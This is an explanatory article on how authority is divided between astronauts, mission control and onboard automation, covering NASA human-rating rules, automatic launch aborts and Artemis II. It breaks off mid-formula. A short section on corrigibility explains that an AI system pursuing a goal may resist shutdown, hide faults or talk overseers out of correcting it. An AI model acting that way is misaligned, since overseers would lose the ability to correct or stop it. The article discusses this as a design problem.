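# Override authority between human crews and onboard automation in spaceflight, and what it teaches about AI

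## Who can command a crewed spacecraft

Override authority in crewed spaceflight is the set of rules that determine whose command prevails when those of astronauts, ground controllers and onboard software conflict, and which actions the software may take without prior human approval. Space agencies have worked on such rules since the 1960s, because a rocket can fail faster than a pilot can react, and a spacecraft can lose radio contact with the people who best know how to repair it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because they build systems that act fast and run for long periods without supervision. They have to decide when such a system may act without approval and how a person can stop it.

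### The parties

NASA (2023) uses the word "crew" only for people on board who have the training to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft. This definition comes from its technical requirements for human rating, the process of certifying that a space system may carry people. It excludes passengers without a mission task. In April 2026, NASA's Artemis II mission flew four crew members around the Moon in the Orion capsule: commander Reid Wiseman, pilot Victor Glover, and mission specialists Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen.

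In mission control in Houston, specialists each watch one system and report to a flight director. During a simulation described in Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2*, flight director Rick Henfling told a reporter, "Nothing happens in the room without FLIGHT's 'Go.'" One controller, the capsule communicator or capcom, talks to the crew. Flight rules, agreed before the mission, set out what to do under stated conditions and guide most of the flight director's decisions. When events fall outside those rules, the decision goes up to a mission management team, whose chair has authority to accept risks to the flight in near real time, according to NASA's *Artemis II Press Kit*. A separate launch director runs the countdown.

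Onboard software can command a crewed spacecraft because it issues commands that no person has sent. Flight computers steer the vehicle, detect failures and recover from some of them, release parachutes, trigger abort systems and relay orders from the ground. An error in any of these jobs can kill the crew, according to NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023). The same computers also carry out commands from people, so a person who overrides one program will often do it through another. Orion's electronics, as NASA describes them, carry out commands from mission control or the crew, and backup software can finish an engine burn or a re-entry without the primary system.

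During launch there is a fourth party, the range safety authority, whose job is to protect the public from the rocket. At Cape Canaveral this is the Eastern Range, which the US Space Force manages, according to New Space Economy. The range uses a flight termination system to destroy a rocket that strays off course. About an hour and a half before Artemis II lifted off, the range reported a fault in its communication with that system. According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), the launch could not go ahead without assurance that the system would work, so the range could have kept the crew on the ground even though it had no part in the flight to the Moon. Engineers ran a test that satisfied the range about fifteen minutes later.

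### The vocabulary

Overriding a control system means taking precedence over what it is doing or is about to do. Manual control is narrower and means the crew's ability to bypass automation and control a system or the flight path directly. A flight director who cancels an engine burn has overridden the plan in the computer, even though nobody has taken manual control.

Most of the confusion comes from the words *automated* and *autonomous*. *Automated* means that a machine does the work instead of a person. *Autonomous*, in NASA's usage, means able to operate without help from Earth, whether a crew or software is in charge on board. Either can apply without the other. The computer that runs the last minutes of a countdown is automated, but it belongs to the launch site, so a rocket that depends on it is not autonomous. Astronauts steering by hand behind the Moon, out of radio contact, are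 fully autonomous but use very little automation. NASA defines autonomy in terms of help from Earth because radio links can fail or be blocked by a moon. For the same reason, it requires that a crewed vehicle be able to perform the functions that keep people alive without talking to mission control, but it doesn't specify whether a person or a computer performs them. NASA described the Artemis II rocket at liftoff as "fully autonomous for flight", although it carried four people and the launch range could still destroy it. NASA meant that the vehicle had separated from its ground connections.

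An abort ends the planned mission or manoeuvre early to save the crew or vehicle. NASA defines the term more narrowly, as a forced early return to Earth, but engineers also speak of aborting a docking or a burn. Safing suspends the plan and puts a system into a state in which it can survive while people work out what went wrong. An inhibit is a setting or device that stops a function from acting, such as a switch position that prevents an automatic shutdown.

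Time to effect is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the harm it causes. It matters more than rank or skill in determining who can hold authority over a decision. A person has to notice the sign, understand it and act, and then the remedy needs time to work. If these steps take longer than the time to effect, the person can't use their authority in time, and the harm occurs unless a machine acts in time. For a controller on Earth, the total also includes the radio delays for the data coming down and the command going up. NASA gives time to effect as the reason a launch abort must start automatically when the vehicle's monitors detect an impending catastrophe.

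### Four powers inside one word

"Override" can mean at least four different powers, as an automatic launch abort illustrates. In such an abort, a computer detects that the rocket is failing and fires motors that pull the capsule clear. An astronaut might want to start an abort that the computer has not begun, veto one that is about to begin, stop one already under way, or switch off the automation so that it cannot begin one.

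The power to start an abort is the easiest to give to people. Using it doesn't depend on the automation, which stays in place as a backup in case the person is slow, and an abort started by mistake usually ends the mission without harming the crew. NASA gives this power to both the crew and ground control during ascent, reasoning that both will probably have more data than the automatic system.

Vetoing an automatic abort by mistake can leave people attached to an exploding rocket. A veto also has to come after the system detects a failure and before it acts, and during a launch there is almost no time between the two. NASA lets crews override automatic aborts only where the override would not itself cause a catastrophe.

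Whether it is useful to stop an action midway depends on the state that leaves the vehicle in. Orion's abort motor burns most of its solid propellant within three seconds and takes the capsule from rest to 400 or 500 miles an hour in two seconds, according to NASA's *Launch Abort System*. A slow approach to another spacecraft has many sensible stopping points, but an abort burn has none.

Unlike the other powers, switching off the automation does not require quick reactions, because a crew can do it calmly, hours ahead. But they then have to judge the automation before they know what it would have done, and the hazard it protected them from remains. The statement "the crew can override the software" leaves out which of these powers the crew has, and over which function.

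### Artemis II from countdown to splashdown

Ten minutes before liftoff, a computer called the ground launch sequencer took over the countdown. People could still stop it, under rules that grew stricter as liftoff approached. According to NASA's press kit, the launch team could pause at six minutes for nearly as long as the launch window lasted. Between six minutes and ninety seconds, they could pause for up to three minutes, and a longer pause reset the clock to ten minutes. With less than ninety seconds left, any pause reset it. About thirty seconds before liftoff, control passed to the rocket's own automated launch sequencer, and from then on any stop would have ended the attempt for the day. Once the solid boosters lit, people could no longer stop the launch. The abort system, which gave the crew a means of escape, became available five minutes and twenty seconds before liftoff, and the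 test director's script included telling the commander so. The range's destruct system was armed and ready fifty seconds later.

In the first minutes of ascent, there were at most a few seconds to decide, and sometimes none. Orion's abort system can activate within milliseconds. The crew and the ground could start an abort. The range could also start one indirectly, because if a rocket veers off its path, the system moves the capsule to safety before destroying the rocket, according to Scientific American. Vetoing an automatic abort was possible in principle but hardly possible in practice, and nobody could usefully have stopped one. NASA also doesn't require manual flying in roughly the first 100,000 feet, where the safe path is so narrow that a pilot could only copy the guidance computer. Orion jettisoned the abort tower three minutes and eighteen seconds after launch, according to NASA's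 *Into the Light* (2026), and any later abort would have relied on the service module's engines.

Once the ship was in orbit, people had hours to act. Orion circled the Earth for about a day so that the crew and controllers could check it while it was still close to home, and during that phase a person could use all four powers. NASA (2026) recorded that the astronauts flew the capsule by hand around the spent upper stage of their rocket for about 70 minutes. With the automatic piloting set aside, they could begin a maneuver, decline one, or stop one partway through. NASA's plan then had the crew return control to Houston.

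The burn that sent Orion to the Moon imposed a deadline on decisions. It lasted five minutes and 49 seconds, and the mission management team polled "Go" beforehand, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026). Dobrijevic (2026), in *'Cabin leak suspected'*, reported Glover's recollection that a warning of a possible cabin leak came fifteen minutes before a crucial burn, and that the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything. Controllers found the cabin pressure stable. Flight director Judd Frieling later called the alarm a "false indication", according to JOE.ie's *Artemis II crew received terrifying message*. The veto was the useful power here because the people involved had enough time to check the warning and find that they should not call off the burn. Stopping the engine partway was a worse option, since it would have left the ship on neither its old orbit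 nor its new course.

Glover had faced a similar situation on an earlier flight, aboard SpaceX's Crew Dragon. An alert indicated that the cooling system had failed, and the only procedure for that failure was an emergency return to Earth. He noticed that other readings showed the cooling working, and his commander called the ground. The alert had come from a momentary bad reading, Glover told Smithsonian Magazine. On Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of 2022, Orion's star cameras registered dust as stars, which put the mission into an abort condition. Controllers waited for the dust to drift away. People tell these stories because they ended well, so they are a poor guide to how often human judgment is more accurate than the alarm. The judgment in these cases consisted of comparing one instrument with another, which takes minutes, and a launch does not allow that much time.

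After the burn, an abort no longer meant a quick trip home. For a while Orion could have turned back directly, but farther out it would have had to swing around the Moon first, on a path that returns to Earth with no further large burn. The crew expected to lose contact for 30 to 50 minutes behind the Moon. During that time the ground had none of the four powers, and any authority people still had rested with the crew. NASA had chosen a trajectory that required very few decisions. On the way home, the ground used its veto in the ordinary way. Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026) reported that mission managers cancelled the crew's second hand-flying session to make time for a propulsion test.

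Re-entry again left little time for decisions. The flight plan allowed thirteen minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the water, and hot plasma blocked the radio for part of that time. No one can stop a re-entry once it has begun. A crew can still change who or what is steering, and can start an action that the automation has missed, if the design gives them a switch for it. They have only a short time to do so. The main parachutes begin to come out at 9,500 feet, when the capsule is falling at about 130 miles an hour. At that speed it would reach the water in about fifty seconds. Once the parachutes are open, neither the crew nor the automation can steer the capsule.

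### From override to corrigibility

During the flight, no one had to wonder whether Orion's software would give up control. It yielded to a hand controller because engineers had built it to, and it had no goals that a shutdown would interfere with. Researchers who study advanced AI cannot assume the same of those systems.

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification or shutdown by its legitimate overseers and does not resist. Resistance includes quiet forms, such as hiding a fault or talking the overseer out of shutting it down. A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it once switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off unless its designers find a way to remove that reason.

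Space programs have spent decades dividing the powers to start, veto, stop and switch off between people and software that responds to conditions engineers specified in advance. Even with such software, NASA accepts that it is very hard to prove a complex program free of hazardous behaviour, and requires some means of containing that behaviour when it occurs. The question is which rules the space programs settled on, and whether those rules would still work for a machine that can learn and plan.

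## How written rules divide authority between crew and software

Most of NASA's rules on override are in a few pages of NASA-STD-8719.29, the human-rating standard it published in December 2023. Each requirement is a sentence containing the word "shall", and most have a rationale or explanatory note below them. The notes matter because the requirements are short and have to cover vehicles nobody had designed yet. NASA tells design teams to work from the intent of a requirement as well as its wording.

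### Which documents are in force

The standard's wording comes from an earlier NASA directive, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (NPR 8705.2C, 2017). NASA no longer allows technical requirements in directives of that type, so it copied the relevant chapter into the standard without changing any requirement. The copying seems to have broken two cross-references. A note on crew-started aborts cites clause 4.3.2 for the power to inhibit an automatic abort, but that clause concerns emergency equipment, and the power is in 4.4.2. The rationale for 4.4.2 cites a clause on failure tolerance, where it should probably cite the general rule on crew control.

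NASA's experts proposed many changes before publication, and the agency deferred them to a later revision suited to its Moon to Mars plans and its partnerships with private companies. That revision had not appeared by September 2026, when NASA's human-rating page still listed the 2023 standard and NPR 8705.2C. NPR 8705.2C passed its expiration date on 10 July 2025, but NASA still had it on its list of directives in May 2026, with no replacement. More than two dozen other directives on that list were also past their dates, so an expired date does not seem to mean that NASA has dropped a rule.

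Two other documents cover many of the same topics. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), which NASA calls HEOMD-003 Revision B, adapts NASA's rules to landers, habitats and other systems that will carry people beyond low Earth orbit. Orion and its rocket stay under the older directive. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS) offers voluntary certification for private spacecraft, and its *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018) bases its requirements on the practice of government programs. *Space systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), was a committee draft in January and may become an international standard.

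### Overriding the software

Under clause 4.4.2, the crew must be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation" unless the transition to manual control would cause a catastrophic event. NASA's examples are overriding the start of an automatic abort, a change of configuration and a change of mode. NASA defines a catastrophic event as the death or permanent disability of someone on board, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to either.

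The words "higher level" limit this power to what a person can do. NASA notes that an astronaut probably could not work the individual valves that meter propellant into an engine, but could work a throttle that moves many valves together. The crew can therefore override what the vehicle as a whole is doing, while the software keeps running the fast, detailed control.

The condition in the clause is about the handover, not about whether the crew's decision is a good one. Suppose that during a quiet coast the software switches to a backup navigation unit, and the crew want to switch back. If the change is safe in itself, they must be able to make it, even if they have misjudged which unit is faulty. In a launch abort, the safety of the handover is hard to separate from the quality of the decision, because a crew who wrongly cancel the abort have no time to correct the mistake. NASA leaves it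 to the program (the organisation that develops and runs the vehicle) and independent reviewers to draw the line between such cases during design and record it in a certification plan. The clause does not give the software the job of judging the crew's reasons during the flight.

Bayt and IAASS both repeat the clause almost word for word, but IAASS adds more safeguards. An override must take at least two independent actions by the operator. Nobody may override an inhibit, such as one of the three barriers that keep an engine from firing close to a space station. To fire the engine, an operator must remove each barrier with a separate command. The computer must also reject a hazardous command that arrives out of sequence or fails a safety check. This gives the computer a limited veto over people, based on criteria that engineers wrote beforehand. NASA's standard has no such rule, although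 it does require that no single mistaken action by an operator cause a catastrophe.

### Flying by hand

Clause 4.5.1 gives the crew manual control of the spacecraft's flight path and attitude, which is the direction it points. Guidance software works out where the vehicle should go, and the flight control system turns that into commands to engines and thrusters. At a minimum, NASA requires that the crew be able to bypass guidance and command the flight control system directly, so that they can fly any path the vehicle is capable of flying. Letting the crew choose among options that guidance has calculated, such as ten landing sites on a touchscreen, does not meet the requirement. This exclusion makes sense because a fault in guidance could make every option wrong.

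The minimum still leaves the crew dependent on the flight control system. NASA describes a separate, independent flight control system as the most robust way to meet the requirement, because it would also bypass failures in navigation and flight control, but does not require one. Two compliant vehicles could therefore differ greatly in how much manual control would help the crew in an emergency.

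The requirement has a written exception for the early climb through the atmosphere. During that climb, a small departure from the planned path could overstress or overheat the vehicle, and the crew can usually learn the limits of a safe path only from the guidance system. The requirement also doesn't apply when a spacecraft has no means of steering, such as a station with no engine available.

Manual control also has to be usable. NASA requires displays, instruments, windows or other tools that show the crew what the vehicle is doing. Pilots score how the vehicle handles on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best. NASA asks for a score of 1 to 3 when nothing has failed and accepts worse scores in some difficult or degraded conditions. IAASS is stricter and asks for 1 or 2 in any task where the vehicle or the people on it could be lost.

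Bayt moved the exception for early ascent out of the requirement and into a note. The exception would matter little for a vehicle leaving the Moon, which has no atmosphere to climb through. But Bayt added a rule that once a lunar ascent begins, the vehicle must be able to finish it without help from the crew or from outside, because the forces of flight might leave the crew unable to act in time, or the radio link might fail. The crew may still override the manoeuvre and steer for themselves during the ascent.

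### What people on board and on Earth must be able to control

For everything else, clause 4.4.1 requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control a system if that ability is necessary for the mission, would prevent a catastrophic event, or would prevent an abort. NASA justifies the last two conditions by saying that in many scenarios the crew improve the system's performance, but it cites no data in the standard for this empirical claim. The standard allows programs to consider reaction time, and whether a person could perform the function at all, when they decide which controls to provide.

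Clause 4.4.3 applies the same test to people who control the vehicle remotely, usually from mission control. Remote control is needed when a crew leaves part of its spacecraft empty, for example when everyone goes down to the lunar surface. NASA requires only enough radio coverage to meet the test, not continuous coverage.

The clause on overriding automation mentions only the crew. The standard has no equivalent clause for controllers on Earth and does not specify whose command prevails if astronauts and controllers disagree. Programs have to settle that in flight rules and the chain of command. IAASS calls for flight rules on every flight.

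Clause 4.3.9 also limits mission control's authority by requiring vital functions to work without contact with Earth. For deep space, Bayt relaxed this rule so that control of a hazard may depend on Earth if the hazard develops slowly and the crew have a vehicle that can take them home, because they can leave. Bayt also extended the rule, saying that programs should aim to make critical functions fully independent of outside control.

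Clause 4.6.1 extends the crew's authority to uncrewed vehicles manoeuvring near a crewed one. The crew must be able to watch such a vehicle's path and send it at least three commands: stop, continue, and break off the approach. They do not need to fly the vehicle, and three commands are few enough to learn and test thoroughly. Bayt kept the requirement in force after docking, until the uncrewed vehicle's guidance and control are safed or out of free-flight mode and the joined vehicles are controlling their attitude together. A similar rule requires that a crew on the Moon be able to monitor an uncrewed lander coming down near them and send whatever commands would prevent a catastrophe.

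### Containing faulty software

Clause 4.3.5 requires that hazardous software behaviour be contained where it would be catastrophic. NASA defines hazardous behaviour as any erroneous output or performance, and the clause covers software both on the ground and on board. The remedy may be automatic or human. NASA says the choice will depend on the phase of flight and how long the behaviour would take to have its effect.

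Spacecraft usually guard against broken hardware by carrying several computers and comparing their outputs. Bayt explained why this can fail against a software fault. If every computer runs the same program, the same unexpected condition, such as a division by zero, can stop them all at once, leaving no working computer for the comparison to identify. The only fix may be to restart a computer, which can take longer than the crew have. A crew override that passes through those computers would fail too.

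Bayt describes three ways a program can respond. The best is a backup that works differently, perhaps with different software, and can control the hazard by itself. If there is enough time before harm occurs, the program may instead plan to recover or repair the software. If neither is possible, it may accept the risk with a written justification. Bayt used the term "blackout zones" for phases of flight in which no available control could prevent a catastrophe in time after a software fault of this kind. In such a phase, the overrides that the rules give the crew cannot help, and the only protection is the work engineers did on the software before launch.

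IAASS has stricter rules for computers than NASA does. When a computer runs a system that could cause a catastrophe, no two failures together may cause one, and at least one of the protections must be independent of the computer. NASA's basic requirement is tolerance of one failure, or more where analysis shows the need. IAASS also wants designers to rely as little as possible on the crew to detect and deal with urgent hazards, and allows it only when there is no alternative and the crew would have adequate time to respond.

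### Starting an ascent abort

During the climb to orbit, the rules let the vehicle start an abort under clause 4.7.1.3, and the crew and ground control under clause 4.7.1.4. They give no other power to as many parties. The crew and ground control don't have to meet a condition like the one for overriding the automation. NASA concedes that monitors cannot detect every failure before it takes effect, which is a reason to let people act on signs that the monitors miss.

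The entry on ground-started aborts in NASA's software handbook, *HR-7142*, adds that violent shaking, a loss of cabin pressure or a medical emergency could leave the crew unable to act, and that controllers can watch trends in data that the crew do not see. The handbook also advises developers to let ground software override the automatic abort system when necessary. This goes further than the standard, which lets controllers start an abort but not prevent one. The advice is optional guidance, so a program could comply with the standard without following it.

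Under clause 4.7.1.5, a destruct command from the range first triggers an abort that carries the capsule clear of the rocket. The program chooses whether the range's "arm" command or its later "fire" command triggers the abort. IAASS likewise requires an automatic abort and a delay before destruction, but its abort rules do not separately require that the crew or the ground be able to start an abort.

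NASA does not count abort systems toward failure tolerance, because an abort rescues people from a catastrophe that has already begun. A program therefore can't use even a good abort system to justify a rocket that tolerates too few failures.

### Why the exceptions exist

Under these clauses, the crew can normally override the automation, and NASA states in advance where they cannot or where the automation may act without waiting for them. The automatic abort is justified by how soon a failure would take effect, and the limit on overrides by the danger of handing over control. Early ascent is harder to classify because it also depends on what the pilot can know.

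NASA never argues in these clauses that the crew should lose an override because software has better judgment. The exception for early ascent comes closest, but it covers only one stretch of flight, where engineers understand the physics well. This makes the exceptions fairly easy to check, since engineers can calculate long before anyone is on board how quickly a failing rocket becomes dangerous, or how far it can stray before it breaks up.

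### Who interprets the rules and grants waivers

Phrases such as "will not cause a catastrophic event" are open to interpretation, and a program under cost and schedule pressure has a stake in how they are interpreted. NASA therefore divides the decision between the program and Technical Authorities, who oversee programs independently. Their authority traces back to the NASA Administrator, and their funding does not come through the program. Separate authorities cover engineering, safety, and health and medicine. The safety authority settles doubts about what the standard means.

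A program that cannot meet a failure tolerance rule may be able to use an exemption already in the rules if it controls the hazard another way, such as with larger design margins. The Technical Authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center, who accepts risk on the crew's behalf, must both agree, except in a few standard cases such as the vehicle's main structure. Bayt listed what reviewers would typically want to know: why the program needs the exemption, how long the hazard lasts, how much time people would have to detect it and react, and how the design has performed on earlier flights. If there is too little time to react, the design has to be more robust.

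A waiver is formal permission not to meet a requirement at all. For deep-space systems, the head of NASA's exploration directorate must endorse each waiver and is accountable for accepting the risk. Waivers of the technical requirements also need agreement from NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, its chief engineer, its chief health and medical officer and the director of Johnson Space Center. Each of them can therefore block a waiver, at least until someone more senior resolves the dispute. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has a waiver on manual control, which has also been the subject of a dispute over the company's Starship lunar lander.

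According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, written under an earlier edition of the agency's project rules, a program manager who received an unwelcome ruling could accept it, appeal to a higher level, or withdraw the request. The Technical Authorities had to settle any differences among themselves before they ruled. NASA also wanted one identifiable person to be responsible for each decision, because otherwise nobody would really be responsible.

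IAASS has its own safety review panel interpret the requirements case by case. A company that cannot meet a requirement files a noncompliance report and may argue that its design achieves equal or greater safety in another way. The company seeks a certificate from the panel, which is outside its chain of command. NASA's reviewers work inside the agency whose programs they restrain, so their independence depends on how well the agency protects it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside advisory body, included technical authority in February 2026 among the connected pressures behind NASA's most significant challenges, along with the loss of experienced staff and the agency's approach to buying spacecraft.

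## Launch aborts and rocket destruct systems: acting without crew consent

NASA requires a crewed vehicle to be able to start an ascent abort by itself (clause 4.7.1.3), which takes a decision away from the crew when they have the most at stake. American capsules have had some version of this since the early 1960s, although each program divided authority between machine and crew differently. Rockets also carry a flight termination system, which can kill the crew and also acts without their consent.

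### How an automatic abort works

The Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo crews to the Moon, had an emergency detection system that could start an abort automatically. Each of the five first-stage engines had three pressure switches, which stayed closed as long as the engine produced about 90 percent of its rated thrust. Three gyroscopes for each axis measured how fast the rocket was turning. NASA's *Saturn V Flight Manual* (1968), written for the Apollo 8 crew, lists three conditions that would trigger an automatic abort: two or more first-stage engines falling below the thrust limit, the rocket turning faster than 4 degrees per second in pitch or yaw or 20 in roll, or the structure just below the spacecraft breaking.

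A single bad reading of thrust or turning rate could not start an abort, because the relays counted a condition only if at least two of the three sensors reported it. IBM's *Apollo-Saturn Emergency Detection System Description* (1966) states that no single failure inside the system may cause a false abort or prevent a real one. Two sensors can't meet both requirements. If either one can trigger an abort, one broken sensor can cause a false abort, and if both must agree, one broken sensor can block a real one. Three sensors with a two-vote threshold can tolerate one failure of either kind. The designers also tripled the relays that switched the automatic abort off, so that one faulty relay could neither disable the protection nor keep it running when the crew wanted it off.

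Once the vote passed, the system shut down the engines, except in the first 30 seconds of flight. Shutting them down that early would have dropped the rocket back on the launch site, so the capsule had to escape while the rocket was still climbing.

The command module, which held the crew, then separated, and a solid-fuel motor on a tower above it pulled it away. If the abort began in the first 42 seconds of flight, a smaller motor also pushed the command module out over the sea, and it dumped its thruster propellant, which might otherwise have caught fire on landing. Eleven seconds after the abort began, small wings called canards opened to help turn the command module blunt end forward. The first parachutes came out at 16 seconds and the main ones at 28. The crew could interrupt this sequence or replace parts of it, but by then they had left the rocket.

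### Mercury and Gemini

The first American astronauts knew their rockets often failed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Abort!*, they watched an Atlas explode in May 1959, the fourth Atlas failure in a row. *Evolution of Abort Management of Crewed Launch Vehicles*, by Herbella, Mingee and Heinsheimer, puts the Mercury-Atlas's success rate at 50 percent when John Glenn flew on it in February 1962.

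Glenn's rocket carried the Abort Sensing and Implementation System, or ASIS. Its designers wanted it to save the astronaut from an imminent explosion without aborting the flight of a healthy rocket. It monitored only 13 measurements, among them the fuel pressure in each of the three engines, tank pressure, hydraulic pressure, electrical power and turning rates. Engineers chose quantities that many faults would disturb. A leak and a failed pump can both cause a loss of pressure, so the system could respond correctly without identifying the fault.

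On the first Mercury-Atlas test flight, in July 1960, engineers recorded what ASIS did without letting it trigger an escape. It produced an abort signal one second before the booster exploded. Nobody could have read a display and agreed to an abort in that time. Even an immediate escape might have come too late, because the Mercury design allowed three seconds for the capsule to reach a safe distance when the range ordered a rocket destroyed.

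The smaller Redstone rocket, which took Mercury capsules on short hops into space, had its own automatic abort system. In January 1961, it aborted Mercury-Redstone 2, which carried a chimpanzee named Ham. The engine burned its propellant too fast and ran out of liquid oxygen about two minutes and 17 seconds after launch, a few seconds before its planned shutdown. The abort system was still monitoring engine pressure, detected the loss, and fired the escape rocket. The engine had in fact stopped, but the capsule was almost at the end of its powered flight and no explosion followed. The escape rocket added speed, and Ham flew higher and farther than planned but survived. A pressure limit that suits most of an engine burn can trigger a needless abort in the last seconds. On the later Saturn V, the sequencer switched off the automatic abort just before the first planned engine shutdown.

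The next program, Gemini, gave the crew more control over aborts. Engineers sorted the Titan rocket's possible failures by how quickly each would become dangerous, and left the astronauts to handle those that gave them enough time to respond. Herbella and colleagues describe a malfunction detection system that fed a cabin display, which the crew relied on to decide whether to shut down the engines and eject.

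Gemini 6A tested this arrangement on 12 December 1965, with Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford on board. The engines lit at 9:54 a.m., and the detection system stopped them little more than a second later. A plug in the rocket's tail had come out too early and started a flight timer, but the system had no sign that the rocket was rising. The rules now called for the crew to eject, because the rocket might have come loose from the pad, but Schirra had felt no movement and decided to stay. Stafford said later that nobody had tested the ejection seats in the cabin's pure oxygen, and that the two men would have gone out like "two Roman candles". The rocket launched successfully three days later.

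Gemini's automation could stop the engines without the crew's consent because a shutdown on the pad put the astronauts in little immediate danger. Ejecting was far more dangerous, and Schirra could feel that the rocket had not lifted off, which the written rule did not take into account.

### Apollo's division between machine, crew and ground

Outside the three automatic conditions, people decided whether to abort an Apollo launch. Hyle, Foggatt and Weber (1972), in *Apollo Experience Report*, divided launch failures by how fast they developed and who could see them. The automatic system or the crew handled failures that led rapidly to catastrophe. If an upper stage stopped too early or too late, the decision was mainly mission control's, because it could track the rocket better than the crew could. Mission control also handled slow guidance faults, which the crew might not notice. For those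 faults, controllers had to know how far the rocket could stray before an abort would violate a limit of the crew or spacecraft, such as the 100 seconds allotted for the crew's procedures.

On a crewed flight, mission control could advise an abort but could not start one. Controllers could light a red lamp in the cabin or call over the radio, and an astronaut then had to twist a hand controller to abort. The crew needed two separate cues before aborting, and NASA counted the lamp as one and the radio call as another. According to IBM's manual, the two cues must not come from the same sensing circuit. If a cabin light indicated a dead engine and the ground reported the same thing from telemetry, the crew had only one cue, since one faulty circuit could have produced both. A light and a felt loss of acceleration counted as two. If the cabin displays and the ground's data disagreed, the crew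 went by the displays.

This rule guarded against false alarms, but following it took time. NASA's flight manual warned that in a large share of urgent failures, the pilot would have to act before any warning lamp lit or call came. The problem was worst at liftoff and stage separation.

The sources differ on when the automatic mode ended. Herbella and colleagues give 100 seconds after liftoff. In the flight manual's launch timeline for Apollo 8, the commander announces the change to manual at two minutes and turns off both the turning-rate trigger and the two-engine trigger. The rocket's sequencer disabled both triggers just before the centre engine's planned stop five seconds later, whatever the crew had done. According to the manual, the mission rules set the binding time, so two minutes was the plan for one flight and may not hold for the others. The 100-second figure may refer to a different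 limit, because the manual restricts two cues for manual aborts, angle of attack and roll error, to the period between 50 and 100 seconds.

After the switch-off, a person had to start any abort during the remaining nine and a half minutes of the climb. By then the rocket was above most of the atmosphere, where it is less likely to break up if it turns the wrong way, so the crew and ground controllers had longer to decide.

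The crew could also withdraw part of the automation's authority earlier. If one engine failed and they confirmed it, they were to switch off the two-engine trigger. Their instructions were to abort if two engines failed together, but to continue the mission if a second engine failed after a confirmed first failure. The relays could not distinguish between these situations, so the crew used the switch to do so.

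### The Shuttle, Crew Dragon and Soyuz

The Space Shuttle had no escape system that could pull its crew clear of a failing rocket. An abort usually meant a different flight plan, such as gliding back to the launch site or across the Atlantic. People made most of those decisions, although the main engines' controllers could shut an engine down automatically. The Shuttle's warning system monitored 120 signals and alerted the crew to problems. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut who went to work for SpaceX, told Smithsonian magazine that crews sometimes had to mentally subtract one set of warning lights from another to work out which box had failed.

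CBS News' *SpaceX Crew Dragon abort system a major boost for crew safety* reports that Shuttle crews had no abort options in the first two minutes of flight, while the solid boosters were firing, so more authority over aborts would not have helped them then. This contradicts *Ground Initiate Ascent Abort Sequence*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, which suggests that a manual abort might have averted the loss of Challenger in 1986. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, while the boosters were still firing and no abort was available.

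SpaceX's Crew Dragon has an escape system that works from the launch pad to orbit. Sensors throughout the Falcon 9 rocket send data to the capsule's flight computer, which fires eight escape engines in the capsule's sides if it detects a major malfunction. The crew can also fire them by pulling and twisting a handle, and ground controllers can command an abort. Commander Douglas Hurley expected the computer to act first in most cases because "the automation is typically faster than a human can react," as he told reporters before the first crewed flight in 2020. In a test that January, the engines carried an empty capsule half a mile from its rocket in 7.5 seconds.

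The escape system also has to be ready before launch, because SpaceX fuels the rocket with the crew already on board. For that first crewed flight, controllers planned to activate the escape system 38 minutes before liftoff and begin fuelling three minutes later, according to Gebhardt's *Examining Crew Dragon’s launch abort modes and splashdown locations*. NASA's *Resilience Launch Escape System Armed* (2020) records the same order on the next crewed flight.

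The computer also chooses what to do after the escape, so an astronaut who triggers the abort by hand still depends on it for nearly everything that follows. Gebhardt lists seven abort modes between liftoff and orbit. In an abort during about the first eight minutes, the capsule would come down along the North American coast. Later modes would use the engines to extend the flight to the sea off Ireland or shorten it, to keep the crew out of the worst of the North Atlantic. In the last mode, for minor problems at the end of the climb, the capsule would go into orbit anyway.

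Reisman justified keeping the handle and the ground command anyway, saying that engineers cannot write a good algorithm for some situations, in which someone has to judge whether a risk is worth taking in the circumstances of that mission. Herbella and colleagues describe a rocket maker's design from the same period that favours the crew more, an emergency detection system for the Atlas V and Delta IV. It shuts down the engines and sends an abort signal to the spacecraft, which then controls the escape. The spacecraft can also start an abort itself or inhibit the automatic one.

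Ground operators, not the crew or the automation, started the Soyuz T-10-1 abort. On 26 September 1983, less than two minutes before liftoff, a faulty valve leaked fuel and fire broke out at the base of the rocket. The cosmonauts, Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov, had no abort control. Two operators in separate rooms, miles from the pad, had to send the command at the same moment. Smithsonian magazine cites an estimate that the capsule left two seconds before the rocket exploded. Both men survived. The two-operator rule gave good protection against one person's mistake, but, as with two sensors that must agree, one failure was enough to block action. Either operator could have blocked the escape by hesitating or losing the link.

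On 11 October 2018, Soyuz MS-10 launched with Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague aboard. About two minutes into the flight, one of the four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the core, and the rocket broke up. The escape system fired automatically, without either man having to start the abort. The main escape tower had come off seconds earlier, as planned, so smaller motors on the nose fairing pulled the capsule away, and it landed about twenty minutes after launch. Astronomy calls the system's performance perfect. A procedure like the one in 1983 would have been very hard to complete in time.

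### When asking is worth the wait

These cases suggest that the value of a person's consent depends on how fast the danger grows and how likely the alarm is to be false. To model this trade-off, suppose an alarm sounds, and let *p* be the chance that it is true. Let *a₀* be the crew's chance of surviving an immediate abort, and *aₜ* their chance of surviving a real emergency if the system waits *t* seconds for someone to agree. Let *d* be the chance that this person correctly rejects a false alarm.

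If the system acts at once, the crew survive with probability *a₀*, whether or not the alarm is true, because they go through an abort either way. If it asks first, there are three possible results:

- The alarm is true, the person agrees, and the crew survive with probability *aₜ*.
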